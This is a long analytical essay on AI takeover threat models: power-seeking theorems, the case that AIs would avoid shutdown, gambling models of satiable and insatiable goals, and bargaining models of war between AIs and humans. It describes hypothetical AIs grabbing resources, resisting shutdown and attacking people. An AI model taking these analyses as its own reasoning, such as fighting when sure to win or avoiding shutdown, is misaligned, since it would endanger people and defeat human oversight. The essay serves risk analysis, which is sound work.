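Suppose an agent cares about what happens in a desert laboratory but not in a valley where people live. If it sends 10 units of energy to the valley to build solar panels, it eventually gets back the 10 units and 5 more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch" because it ties up resources for a while but eventually returns them all. They prove that if the agent has the 10 units to spare, adding the cheap lunch to a plan that takes nothing from the valley never makes the plan worse. If the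 laboratory can use the extra 5 units, the plan gets better, and the agent builds the panels.

An agent that can harvest a thousand deserts still gains by harvesting the valley too, as long as it has a use for the energy and the valley yields more than harvesting it uses up. Even an agent that cares about the valley may build there. If it values an untouched valley at 3 points and the laboratory can turn the 5 extra units into 4 points, it will build. It will trade with the people who live there only as long as trade gains it more than force would.

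The model leaves out the most obvious reason for restraint, which is the risk of retaliation. What happens in a region depends only on that region's state and what the agent does there, so people in the valley can resist the builders but cannot cross the desert and destroy the laboratory. The agent also knows exactly how each plan will turn out. The result therefore applies to an agent that is already much stronger than everyone else and has little to fear, and it gives no reason to think that a weaker agent would start a fight.

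### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), proved the best-known theorems on the subject. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones by a factor γ per step, with γ between 0 and 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a simplified statement of the theorems. The power of a state s is

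Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward the agent gets by acting as well as possible from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. Power is therefore how well the agent can do in future, on average, when its rewards are not known in advance. The factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to shutdown, a single state that it can never leave. The other leads to a room with three states, and the agent can stay in any of them. The four states carry four different rewards, and γ is close to 1, so the agent's best choice depends almost entirely on where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards to the states. In 18 of them the largest reward is in the room, so avoiding shutdown is the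 best choice for three-quarters of the possible goals. More generally, the theorems show that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, then at least as many ways of assigning the rewards give the first state more power as give the second more power. Under some further conditions, moving towards the first state also tends to be the best choice.

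Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to agents that act perfectly in environments they fully understand. The theorems are not about energy or land. The researchers conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care about the distant future would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The philosopher Thorstad shows how much the result depends on how one counts states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states, then 100 out of every 103 assignments of rewards put the largest reward there. If the theorem predicts behaviour, engineers can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. But counting states is a poor way to predict what a clever machine would do if the machine would see that Dreamland is just another way of being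 switched off.

This objection defeats the argument that counts possible goals, but it does not apply to a machine whose goal concerns the outside world, such as curing a disease or making money for a company. A machine trying to cure a disease would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because either would stop it from curing anyone. The case for expecting such a machine to seek resources rests on what its goal is about, so it does not need a theorem about most possible goals.

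Thorstad's other main objection is that training does not pick goals at random. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but this does not mean that he narrowly escaped becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would increase the number of wicked goals he could have without making him any more likely to have one. Tarsney agrees that his theorems do not establish whether the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

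Developers' choices could make a machine less or more acquisitive than one with a random goal. A company might train a system to respect property and accept shutdown. It might also train the system to maximise profit, for which money and computing power are more useful than for the average goal.

### Selection for machines that keep more

Warwick and Moravec thought that competition would favour ambitious machines even if few designers wanted them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed this idea in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well variants spread. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers make many versions and build new ones from old ones, and companies and armies adopt those that help them win. Over time this could favour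 systems that deceive, look after themselves and gather power.

For example, suppose 1,000 machines start with equal resources. One reinvests what it earns, and its resources grow by 20 per cent a year. The other 999 don't want more than they have, so they spend all their income on their goals and do not grow. After about 38 years, the first machine has as many resources as the other 999 combined, although no machine has changed its goals.

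The argument holds only if the acquisitive machines can keep growing without anyone stopping them, and if machines vary to begin with. If all machines are exact copies of one contented system, there are no acquisitive ones for selection to favor. Machines that protect their goals from change, a tendency on Bostrom's list, would vary less from one generation to the next.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, rejects the comparison with nature. Animals compete for food and mates, so evolution gave them a desire to take resources and keep others away from them. AI systems compete for users, who prefer systems that do what they ask. He concludes that selection makes AI submissive. He worries instead that it will flatter people and encourage their delusions.

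Heylighen is right about what most customers choose. But a user can also want resources, and an investment firm will prefer the program that makes it richer. People also select whatever looks useful. Rye probably began as a weed in wheat fields and came to resemble wheat because farmers pulled up the rye plants they could tell from wheat. Heylighen's argument also holds only while people do the selecting. Machines that pay for their own hardware, like Moravec's Exes, do not need to please a user.

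### From useful to catastrophic

Even if resources help with nearly every goal, machines would not necessarily take the land people live on. Thorstad separates three claims that writers on the subject tend to treat as one. The first is that resources would help many agents achieve their goals, the second is that many agents will pursue resources, and the third is that many agents will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. The prediction of catastrophe depends on the third claim, but the formal results mainly support the first.

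His example is money, which would help him with many of his goals. He hopes his employer will keep paying him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. An agent with several values does not give up the rest to get something that serves some of them.

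Gallow reached a similar conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* by asking what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including resources. A bias makes a choice only somewhat more likely. Disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

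Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that Gallow mostly studied single decisions, whereas a dangerous machine would make a long series of them, and resources gained early would help it later. They add that his shorter discussion of series of decisions does not contradict instrumental convergence. Their reply is fair, but it shows only that his paper does not rule out the danger.

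Nathaniel Sharadin objects that an agent should compare each course of action with the alternatives. Seizing everything might be better than having nothing, but a moderate amount of resources may serve most goals just as well with much less risk. A specialised plan may also work better than a general hunt for power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a machine with enough capacity could carry out the specialised plan and gather power as well, just as people both drink water and exercise. They also think that for a machine far superior to humanity, taking over would be easy and would therefore use few resources.

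Much of the disagreement depends on how much a machine would lose by fighting. Sharadin's comparison is convincing for a machine that might be defeated. But if the machine is certain to win and would lose almost nothing, even a small benefit is a reason to fight, and only other values, such as the respect for the law that Thorstad describes, could stop it.

Thorstad expects AI systems to have such values. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The reply shows that language models do not interpret instructions as crudely as Russell's machine does. It is weaker evidence about how they would act, because a system can describe the right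 action without taking it. Experiments that give models tools and something to gain are a better test of how they act.

Older, simpler systems have sometimes learned to value the means instead of the end. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When they moved it to places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A machine that had similarly learned to value money or computing power for its own sake would want more even after completing its original task. Thorstad doubts that a language model would make this mistake, since any current one can explain what is wrong with it. But understanding a mistake does not always prevent it. Many rich people keep pursuing money even though they know that more of it will not make them happier.

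### Does a machine need one overriding goal?

The paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, has a single goal that overrides everything else. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which shows little sign of a single goal. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they predict what a person would plausibly write next. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong".

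Human writing also contains a great deal of conquest, fraud and greed, and a model can continue a story about a bank robber as easily as a sermon. Developers then train the models further, often by rewarding them for completing difficult tasks, which could strengthen habits that training on ordinary text would not.

Heylighen also argues that no real machine could maximise a goal in the way the theory requires. With about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, a chess game can go in about 4 × 10^88 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe, and life has many more possibilities than chess. He concludes that instrumental convergence cannot occur. But chess programs beat every human without searching all those games. Traditional programs did this partly by counting pieces, because having more pieces helps in most positions. A machine that cannot calculate everything may therefore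 rely more on generally useful resources than one that can.

A stronger objection comes from Turner himself, who argued in 2022 that rewards in training shape a system's habits without becoming its goal. A trained system might then be a bundle of rules of thumb that apply in different situations and sometimes conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers will want machines that can plan, because planning is so useful, and that a machine that plans will recognise that resources help. Rules of thumb can also favour gathering power, as they do in many people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede, however, that a system guided by rules of thumb might be less drawn to extreme measures.

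Omohundro expected self-improving machines to remove their own inconsistencies. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink it started with and less money, so it has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Tarsney assumes consistent agents in his proofs but doubts that this kind of pressure would produce them. Consistent agents can have many different goals, and whether one wants unlimited resources depends on its goals.

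### Satiable and insatiable goals

A goal is satiable if it can be fulfilled, or nearly fulfilled, with limited resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw a related distinction between closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, and open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure. They think developers have strong incentives to build machines with open-ended goals. Some modest-sounding goals are insatiable too. A machine whose only goal is to keep running as long as possible can always use more stored fuel.

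Suppose an agent securely holds 10 per cent of all resources. It can keep them, or gamble on a 60 per cent chance of getting everything and a 40 per cent chance of being left with nothing. If the value it gets is proportional to its share, and holding everything is worth 1, then keeping its share is worth 0.1 and the gamble is worth 0.6 on average, so it gambles.

Now suppose its value is 1 − e^(−50r), which rises steeply at first and then levels off. Its 10 per cent is worth 1 − e^(−5), or about 0.99. Having everything is worth almost 1, so the gamble is worth about 0.6, and the agent keeps what it has.

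The table gives the chance of winning above which each agent would gamble, for different secure shares.

| Share the agent holds securely | Insatiable agent gambles above | Satiable agent gambles above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 91.8% |
| 2% | 2% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 39.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.9% |

A satiable agent is cautious only when it has enough. With less than about 1.8 per cent of resources, this one would also take the 60 per cent gamble. It would do the same with 10 per cent if people were more than about 40 per cent likely to take everything from it, because keeping its share would then be worth less than 0.6. People who want to live peacefully with a satiable machine therefore have a reason to let it keep enough for its goal and to convince it that they will.

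Satiable goals also give less protection against a machine that is almost sure to win. With a 99.9 per cent chance of success, even the satiable agent with 10 per cent would gamble, because it would gain slightly. Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it could keep using resources to check its count.

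But such gains are tiny, and a small amount of concern for people would outweigh them. If success is certain, the satiable agent gains only 0.007 by taking everything, so it will hold back if it counts the harm to humans as a loss of 0.01. The insatiable agent gains 0.9 and would need to care more than 100 times as much to hold back. Making a machine's goals satiable would therefore make it much easier to defeat premise 5, that machines will not care enough about humans to refrain.

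A machine with many values would probably fall in between. Suppose nine-tenths of its value comes from the satiable goal and one-tenth from the insatiable one. With a secure 10 per cent of resources, it would gamble only if its chance of winning were above about 90 per cent. Having many goals would therefore make it much more careful than a paperclip maximiser. But once the satiable goals were nearly fulfilled, almost all the benefit of further resources would come from the insatiable one, so the machine would still have a reason to take more if it could do so safely.

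## Whether there is enough energy, matter and space for both

Even a machine that always seeks more resources need not take them from people. Nearly all the energy and matter in the solar system is beyond Earth, and some writers conclude that superintelligent machines and humans would have little to fight over. This challenges premise 3, that what humans live on is worth taking, and the claim in premise 4 that taking it is better than going elsewhere.

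### How much energy and matter there is

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 of them, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses the same share in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, or 20 terawatts, according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*.

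| Flow of energy | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Sunlight falling on enough maize to feed 8 billion people | 4 × 10^14 | 1 in 1 trillion |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 1 in 19 trillion |
| Energy that human bodies run on | 8 × 10^11 | 1 in 475 trillion |

The maize row assumes that a hectare feeds 40 people, as in the earlier farmland example, and receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. The last row gives Yudkowsky's figure of 100 watts per person.

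Earth's share of useful matter is much larger than its share of sunlight. It has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. The whole asteroid belt weighs only about 3 per cent as much as the Moon, though that is still some 300 million tonnes of rock and metal for every person alive. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Most of it is hydrogen and helium, but the small remainder, which includes carbon, silicon and iron, weighs as much as several thousand Earths, though nobody knows how to extract it.

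A machine could not easily use most of Earth's matter. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take about 2 × 10^32 joules, roughly what the Sun emits in a week. A machine using only the sunlight that reaches Earth would need around 40 million years to do it. So a machine could dismantle Earth only after capturing a large part of the Sun's output, and until then it would be limited to the crust, the oceans and the air.

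### Reasons for machines to go elsewhere

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that advanced AIs will mostly leave Earth for space, which has far more resources than the thin layer of the planet where life exists. Space is hostile to people, but suitable robots could do well there. He also expects AIs to be interested mainly in other AIs, because beings tend to compete and cooperate with those whose goals resemble their own.

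Space has practical advantages for machines too. A solar panel orbiting the Sun avoids night, clouds and rain, and a factory on an asteroid can launch its products with very little fuel. But cooling is harder because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a data centre in space needs large radiators.

Schmidhuber's argument gives machines a good reason to go to space but a weaker one to leave Earth alone. Humans are also mostly interested in other humans, yet they have cleared a great deal of forest where other species lived. Machines that go to space might not stay away, either. Hal Finney, a programmer on the extropians' mailing list, noted in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) that Moravec expected his robots in space to leave Earth alone only temporarily.

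James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, thought machines would stay on Earth and that this would protect people. In *Novacene* (2019), he argued that the Sun is slowly getting hotter and that living things help keep Earth cool. Electronic beings would also need a cool planet, so they would want to preserve the plants and microbes that regulate its climate. Lovelock expected them to think roughly 10,000 times faster than people and to regard humans much as humans regard plants.

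However, machines and humans would not necessarily want the same temperature. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to absolute temperature, so machines might prefer an Earth at −50 °C, which is too cold for crops. Lovelock's argument also gives machines more reason to protect plants and plankton than people, who do little to cool the planet. Machines that can build in space could cool Earth with sunshades instead, and would then not need the plankton.

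### Growth starts on Earth

The machines' first factories, power stations and mines will be on Earth, because the existing ones are. Until the machines can build their own rockets and robots, they cannot use the metal in asteroids and have to share the electricity grid and ports with everyone else.

Energy use could grow a lot during this early period. Earth intercepts nearly 9,000 times as much energy as people now use, so an economy could double its energy use about 13 times before matching that amount. People would be in trouble well before then. Space would relieve the pressure only if machines moved most of their growth there early, when building on Earth would probably still be cheaper.

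Competition would increase the disadvantage of waiting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists "races to grab offworld resources" among the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring. If the first to arrive can claim the best asteroids or orbits, abundance in space gives each competitor a reason to use Earth's resources faster to get there sooner.

### Waste heat

Machines could also make Earth uninhabitable without taking anything from people. Nearly all the energy a computer or factory uses ends up as heat. Earth can get rid of extra heat only by getting warmer, which makes it radiate more into space.

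Earth absorbs about 70 per cent of the sunlight it intercepts, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts. One per cent of this, 1.2 × 10^15 watts, is 60 times what people use now. Energy use would reach that level in about 140 years if it grew by 3 per cent a year, or in about six years if it doubled every year.

| Heat released, compared with absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 3% annual growth | Years if use doubles annually | Direct warming |
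|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 140 | 6 | 0.7 °C |
| 10% | 600 | 220 | 9 | 7 °C |
| 100% | 6,000 | 290 | 13 | 55 °C |

The last column leaves out feedbacks, such as the heat trapped by the extra water vapour in warmer air. Using the standard estimate that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 3 °C, the first row would eventually add nearly 2 °C to the warming caused by greenhouse gases. People could probably live with that, but the second row, only about three doublings later, would be a catastrophe.

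Energy Central describes slower growth, with energy use rising tenfold each century. After 400 years, people would use more energy than Earth receives from the sun, and the surface would be hot enough to boil water. The formula behind the table gives about 95 °C even without feedbacks.

Yearly doubling is a strong assumption, especially as the calculation starts from all human energy use. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts, or a quarter of one per cent of the 20 terawatts. If data centres' electricity use doubled every year, it would take about 15 years to reach the first row. It could not keep growing that fast without automated factories that build power stations and more factories.

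How much an economy heats the planet also depends on its energy source. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels all add heat, as does power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less, because most of the sunlight they collect would have become heat anyway. But at the 40 watts per square metre in the farmland example, panels producing 1.2 × 10^15 watts would cover 30 million square kilometres, a fifth of all land. An economy of that size would therefore either heat the planet noticeably or need an enormous amount of land.

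Machines could tolerate far more warming than people can. Many processors run at 70 °C or more, but a healthy person can die within hours in humid air at 35 °C, because sweat no longer evaporates. An AI that built fusion plants until its own equipment began to overheat would stop too late for humans. Yudkowsky described this outcome on the podcast *Hard Fork*, and Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* quotes him as saying "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

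None of this requires a machine to want resources for itself. A data centre gives off the same heat whether a person or a machine ordered the computation, so the point holds even if Heylighen is right that language models have no such desire.

The astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam consider three outcomes for a civilisation whose energy use keeps growing, according to Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero*. It can overheat its planet, stop the growth, or expand into space, where it can manage the heat more easily. Machines that wanted to keep Earth habitable could also use sunshades for a while. Blocking 1 per cent of sunlight would offset the heat in the first row and do very little harm to crops, but offsetting the heat in the last row would leave the planet dark.

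### Atoms and sunlight

Yudkowsky's best-known sentence about AI is that it neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, quotes it in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which describes what a completely indifferent superintelligence would do.

Taken literally, the sentence refers to a very small amount of matter. All human bodies together weigh about 400 million tonnes, as much as an asteroid 700 metres across. Things people need, such as farmland, water and a mild climate, are worth much more to a machine than the people are.

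Soares's argument from the energy in the biosphere is stronger. He writes that burning everything alive on a square metre of Earth would release about ten times the energy that square metre gets from sunlight in a day, though he says he is quoting the figure from memory. The figure is about right for land but too high for the planet as a whole. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of them would release about 2 × 10^22 joules. Earth intercepts that much sunlight in a day and a half, and the Sun emits it in about 50 millionths of a second.

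Soares responds to this comparison by arguing that a machine can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere. In his model with Benson-Tilsen, the agent likewise harvests the inhabited valley as well as the deserts.

The machine could also kill people by taking only the Sun's light. Yudkowsky's essay describes a Dyson shell, a vast set of collectors that surrounds the Sun and captures its light. To keep Earth alive, the machine would have to leave a hole in the shell, giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of the light it could collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but does not give to everyone who asks.

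A Dyson shell inside Earth's orbit would give off the energy it used as infrared radiation, and some of that would reach Earth and might keep it from freezing, though Soares writes that the planet would freeze. Plants cannot grow in infrared light, so people would still starve unless someone provided lamps for growing crops.

Some readers objected that rich people, including Arnault, give a lot to charity. Yudkowsky had anticipated this and said his point was only that being able to afford something is no reason to pay for it. Another objection is that humans would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, which is a more sympathetic request than asking a stranger for money. Many people who would refuse a beggar would not evict a tenant over $77. But this appeal would sway only someone who cares at least a little about fairness or the tenant, and Yudkowsky is discussing a machine that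 cares about neither.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) applies the same reasoning to resources in general. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that machines that used the world's resources for their own ends would kill people as a side effect.

The argument refutes the claim that a big solar system is enough to keep people safe. Yudkowsky adds that if a machine did care about people, the solar system would not need to be big, since 800 gigawatts could keep every human body running. This understates how much abundance helps. A machine would need to care about people a great deal to give up half its energy to spare them, but even one with insatiable goals might need to care only very slightly if it has to give up less than a billionth.

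### Would very slight concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made this objection in a reply to Soares. He estimated that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's present income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature, honouring gods they doubt exist and many other minor concerns. An AI would have to be remarkably single-minded to have no such concerns.

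Christiano thought sparing people would mainly delay the machines, because they would have to expand more carefully to keep Earth habitable. He guessed the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, also puts the delay at probably less than a month, and the loss at well under a billionth of the resources machines could eventually reach. Bostrom's figures in *Astronomical Waste* support this. If a delay of ten million years reduces the future's potential value by at most 1 per cent, then a month's delay reduces it by less than one part in ten billion.

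Soares accepts that sparing people would take few resources. His main reply is that an AI would have to care about people in the right way, which he thinks is almost as hard to achieve as full alignment. He and Yudkowsky give examples of how this could go wrong in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Or it might preserve humans but edit them to suit its other preferences, much as conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could.

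Christiano thinks people who want to help others usually notice when the others hate the proposed help, and try something else. A superintelligence would certainly understand that people do not want it to kill or rewrite them. This makes some of the supplement's examples less plausible, since they depend on an AI that cares what people want but ignores what they say about it. The difficulty remains, however, because an AI could understand an objection without caring about it. An AI might also have a slight preference for humans to die. Christiano notes that when sparing humans would take so few resources, such a preference would matter as much as an equally slight preference for them to live.

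Even an AI whose concern for people was well directed might save only some of what they value. Greenblatt points out that an AI could boil the oceans while keeping humans alive in a shelter. It could also scan their brains and run them as uploads, which might take only a trillionth of its resources.

The figure of a billionth applies to a patient machine with no rivals. Greenblatt lists impatience as one reason slight concern for humans might not be enough. If a machine values everything 5 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the total value by about 0.4 per cent, or four million times a billionth.

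Competition between machines has a similar effect. Suppose two equally large groups of machines double in size every year and eventually divide the solar system in proportion to their size. If one group pauses for a month to protect people, its share falls from 50 to 48.6 per cent, and in a war it might lose the rest as well. Christiano considers this kind of conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead so quickly that fights over resources would be short.

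Soares also gives a reason for a superintelligence to kill people that has little to do with their resources. They might build another superintelligence, and he thinks taking humanity apart would be easier than watching it forever. One commenter replied that several AI guards for each human would use little energy compared with the human's own metabolism, so a machine that already ran the solar system could spare the energy. A weaker machine that was still trying to secure its position might not be able to.

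Greenblatt has estimated these risks in notes he calls low-effort and very speculative. Assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over, he gives an 85 per cent chance that they have at least a slight motivation to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. If they do, he gives about a 15 per cent chance that this motivation is not enough. He concludes that industrial expansion has about a 25 per cent chance of killing a large fraction of humanity. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, he expects about half of humanity to die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

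The result depends mostly on how likely the machines are to have slight concern for people. Greenblatt puts that chance at 85 per cent, and the chance that such concern would be enough to save people from industrial expansion also at 85 per cent, for a combined chance of about 72 per cent. A reader who replied to him put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 12 per cent for that estimate lowers the combined chance to about 10 per cent.

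## Why two sides that could share might still fight

A machine that cares nothing for people may still have a selfish reason not to attack them, because fighting would destroy power stations and data centres and use up both sides' energy and metal on weapons. If the two sides could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could divide the resources that way at the start and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Political scientists study why countries fail to make such deals and go to war instead, and much of their work also applies to machines.

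### Deals that both sides prefer to war

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the standard model. Suppose machines and humans both want a stock of resources worth 1 in total. The winner of a war takes all of it, and the machines win with probability p. Fighting costs the machines c and the humans d, in the same units. On average, war then gives the machines p − c and the humans 1 − p − d. Both sides do better than this if they agree to give the machines any share x for which

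p − c < x < p + d

The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning all the resources, and would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of them by fighting. War is then worth 40 per cent to each side, so both prefer any deal that gives the machines between 40 and 60 per cent. If the machines had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the range would move to between 70 and 90 per cent for the machines. Humans would get less than before, but still more than they could expect from fighting.

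The model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling. A machine that values resources in proportion to its share meets this condition, and a satiable machine is even easier to satisfy. The satiable machine in the earlier example, which gets nearly all the value it can from a tenth of the resources, would accept 1.4 per cent rather than fight at even odds, even if the war itself did it no harm. But a machine that needs 90 per cent of the resources to achieve its goal, and gains nothing from less, would rather fight at even odds than accept 60 per cent, the most that humans would give. Fearon doubted that many national leaders had been gamblers of this kind, with Hitler as a possible exception, because leaders usually want to keep the territory and power they have. A machine might not care about keeping what it has.

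The resources must also be divisible. Fearon thought that countries could nearly always arrange this, since they can pay each other or trade one issue for another. He noted that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that even when a prize is indivisible, there are deals both sides would prefer to fighting. But Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain in *Causes of War* that the loser of a coin toss may refuse to accept the result. Energy and land are easy to divide, so this is a bigger problem in disputes over who controls an off-switch.

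### Disagreement about who would win

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He left out much weaker systems because they could do little harm, and far stronger ones because they would not negotiate with humans. The systems could fight without a government of their own. They might begin with strikes against the companies that use them, then pool money for their own protection, and perhaps fight a civil war in a weak state. Goldstein thinks three causes of war are especially likely between such systems and humans: poor information about each other's strength, shifts in power, and a lack of shared conventions for limiting a war.

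Poor information leads to war when both sides are too optimistic. Suppose the machines think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, while humans think the machines' chance is 40 per cent. If fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10 per cent of the resources, the machines will refuse anything below 60 per cent, and humans will refuse to give up more than 50 per cent. With these losses, no deal is possible whenever the machines' estimate of their own chances is more than 20 percentage points above the humans' estimate. If each side underestimates its own chances, the range of deals both would accept gets wider.

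Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of a war would be hard to predict. For example, nobody knows how to turn a test score into a chance of winning, and humans and machines have never fought a war before. Both sides might be equally unsure and so not disagree, but he also expects AIs and humans to analyse evidence differently, and many people to assume that machines will always be docile. People who were certain of victory would offer the machines at most 10 per cent, while machines that expected an even fight would accept no less than 40 per cent.

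Two rational sides could in principle remove the disagreement by telling each other what they know. Fearon pointed out that each has a reason to bluff, because a side that looks stronger gets a better deal. A side can also lose an advantage by proving that it has one. An AI that could disable an army's network through a software flaw would have to reveal the flaw to prove this, and engineers would then fix it.

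Baliga and Sjöström describe a stronger result. If each side has private knowledge of its own military strength, no negotiating procedure can guarantee peace, even if any agreement would be binding. A strong side will fight unless it gets more than a weak side would. But then a weak side will claim to be strong, unless the claim carries some risk of war. If both sides know p, the machines' chance of winning, and keep secret only how much a war would harm them, a mediator can prevent war by giving the machines the share p, which each side will prefer to fighting.

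Secrets about strength may matter less in practice than these results suggest. If they were important, leaders would take an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that it was stronger than they had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He suspected that leaders' limited ability to analyse a complicated situation mattered more, which supports Goldstein's worry that two kinds of mind could interpret the same evidence differently. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ends in war and another does not is like explaining a coin toss. A poor understanding of AI would therefore make war more likely without making it possible to predict which crises would end in war.

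### Shifting power

Even if both sides agree about their chances of winning today, they may fight because they expect those chances to change. *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, shows how in a two-period version of the model. Suppose the machines have a 50 per cent chance of winning now and will have a 90 per cent chance later. A war now would settle who gets the resources in both periods.

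If humans attack now, they get an average of 0.5 in each of the two periods and lose 0.1 to the war, for a total of 0.9. If they keep the peace, the machines can later demand everything, because war would then be worth 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0 to humans. In return, the machines can offer only a larger share now, at most all of the first period's resources, which are worth 1. A peaceful deal is therefore still possible, but the machines would have to give up at least nine-tenths of the resources while they were weak.

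But the later period would probably be much longer. If it counts twice as much as the first, attacking gives humans 0.5 + (2 × 0.5) − 0.1 = 1.4, while keeping the peace still gives them at most 1, so they attack.

| Weight of the later period | Humans' payoff from attacking now | Most they can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

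The war is wasteful for both sides. With a weight of 2, each side gets 1.4 from fighting but would get 1.5 from an equal split in both periods. The machines would agree to this split while they were weak, but once they were strong they could take everything, and nobody could hold them to the agreement. This is a commitment problem, in which a side cannot bind itself to keep an agreement once it would gain by breaking it.

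This would be a preventive war, like the Terrans' first strike in de Garis's forecast. Fearon stressed that such a war can happen even when both sides know each other's strength and motives perfectly. The Terrans attack because they fear extermination, but in Fearon's account the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects the other side to attack.

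The speed of the change matters a great deal. In Fearon's own version, which has no last period, the declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > d(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the machines' chances before and after the change, and δ is how much humans value each period compared with the one before. Suppose δ is 0.8 and d is 0.1. If the machines' chance jumps from 0.5 to 0.9, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.004, so humans attack. If it rises by 0.1 per period instead, the left side is negative at every step, and the machines can keep buying peace until they reach 0.9.

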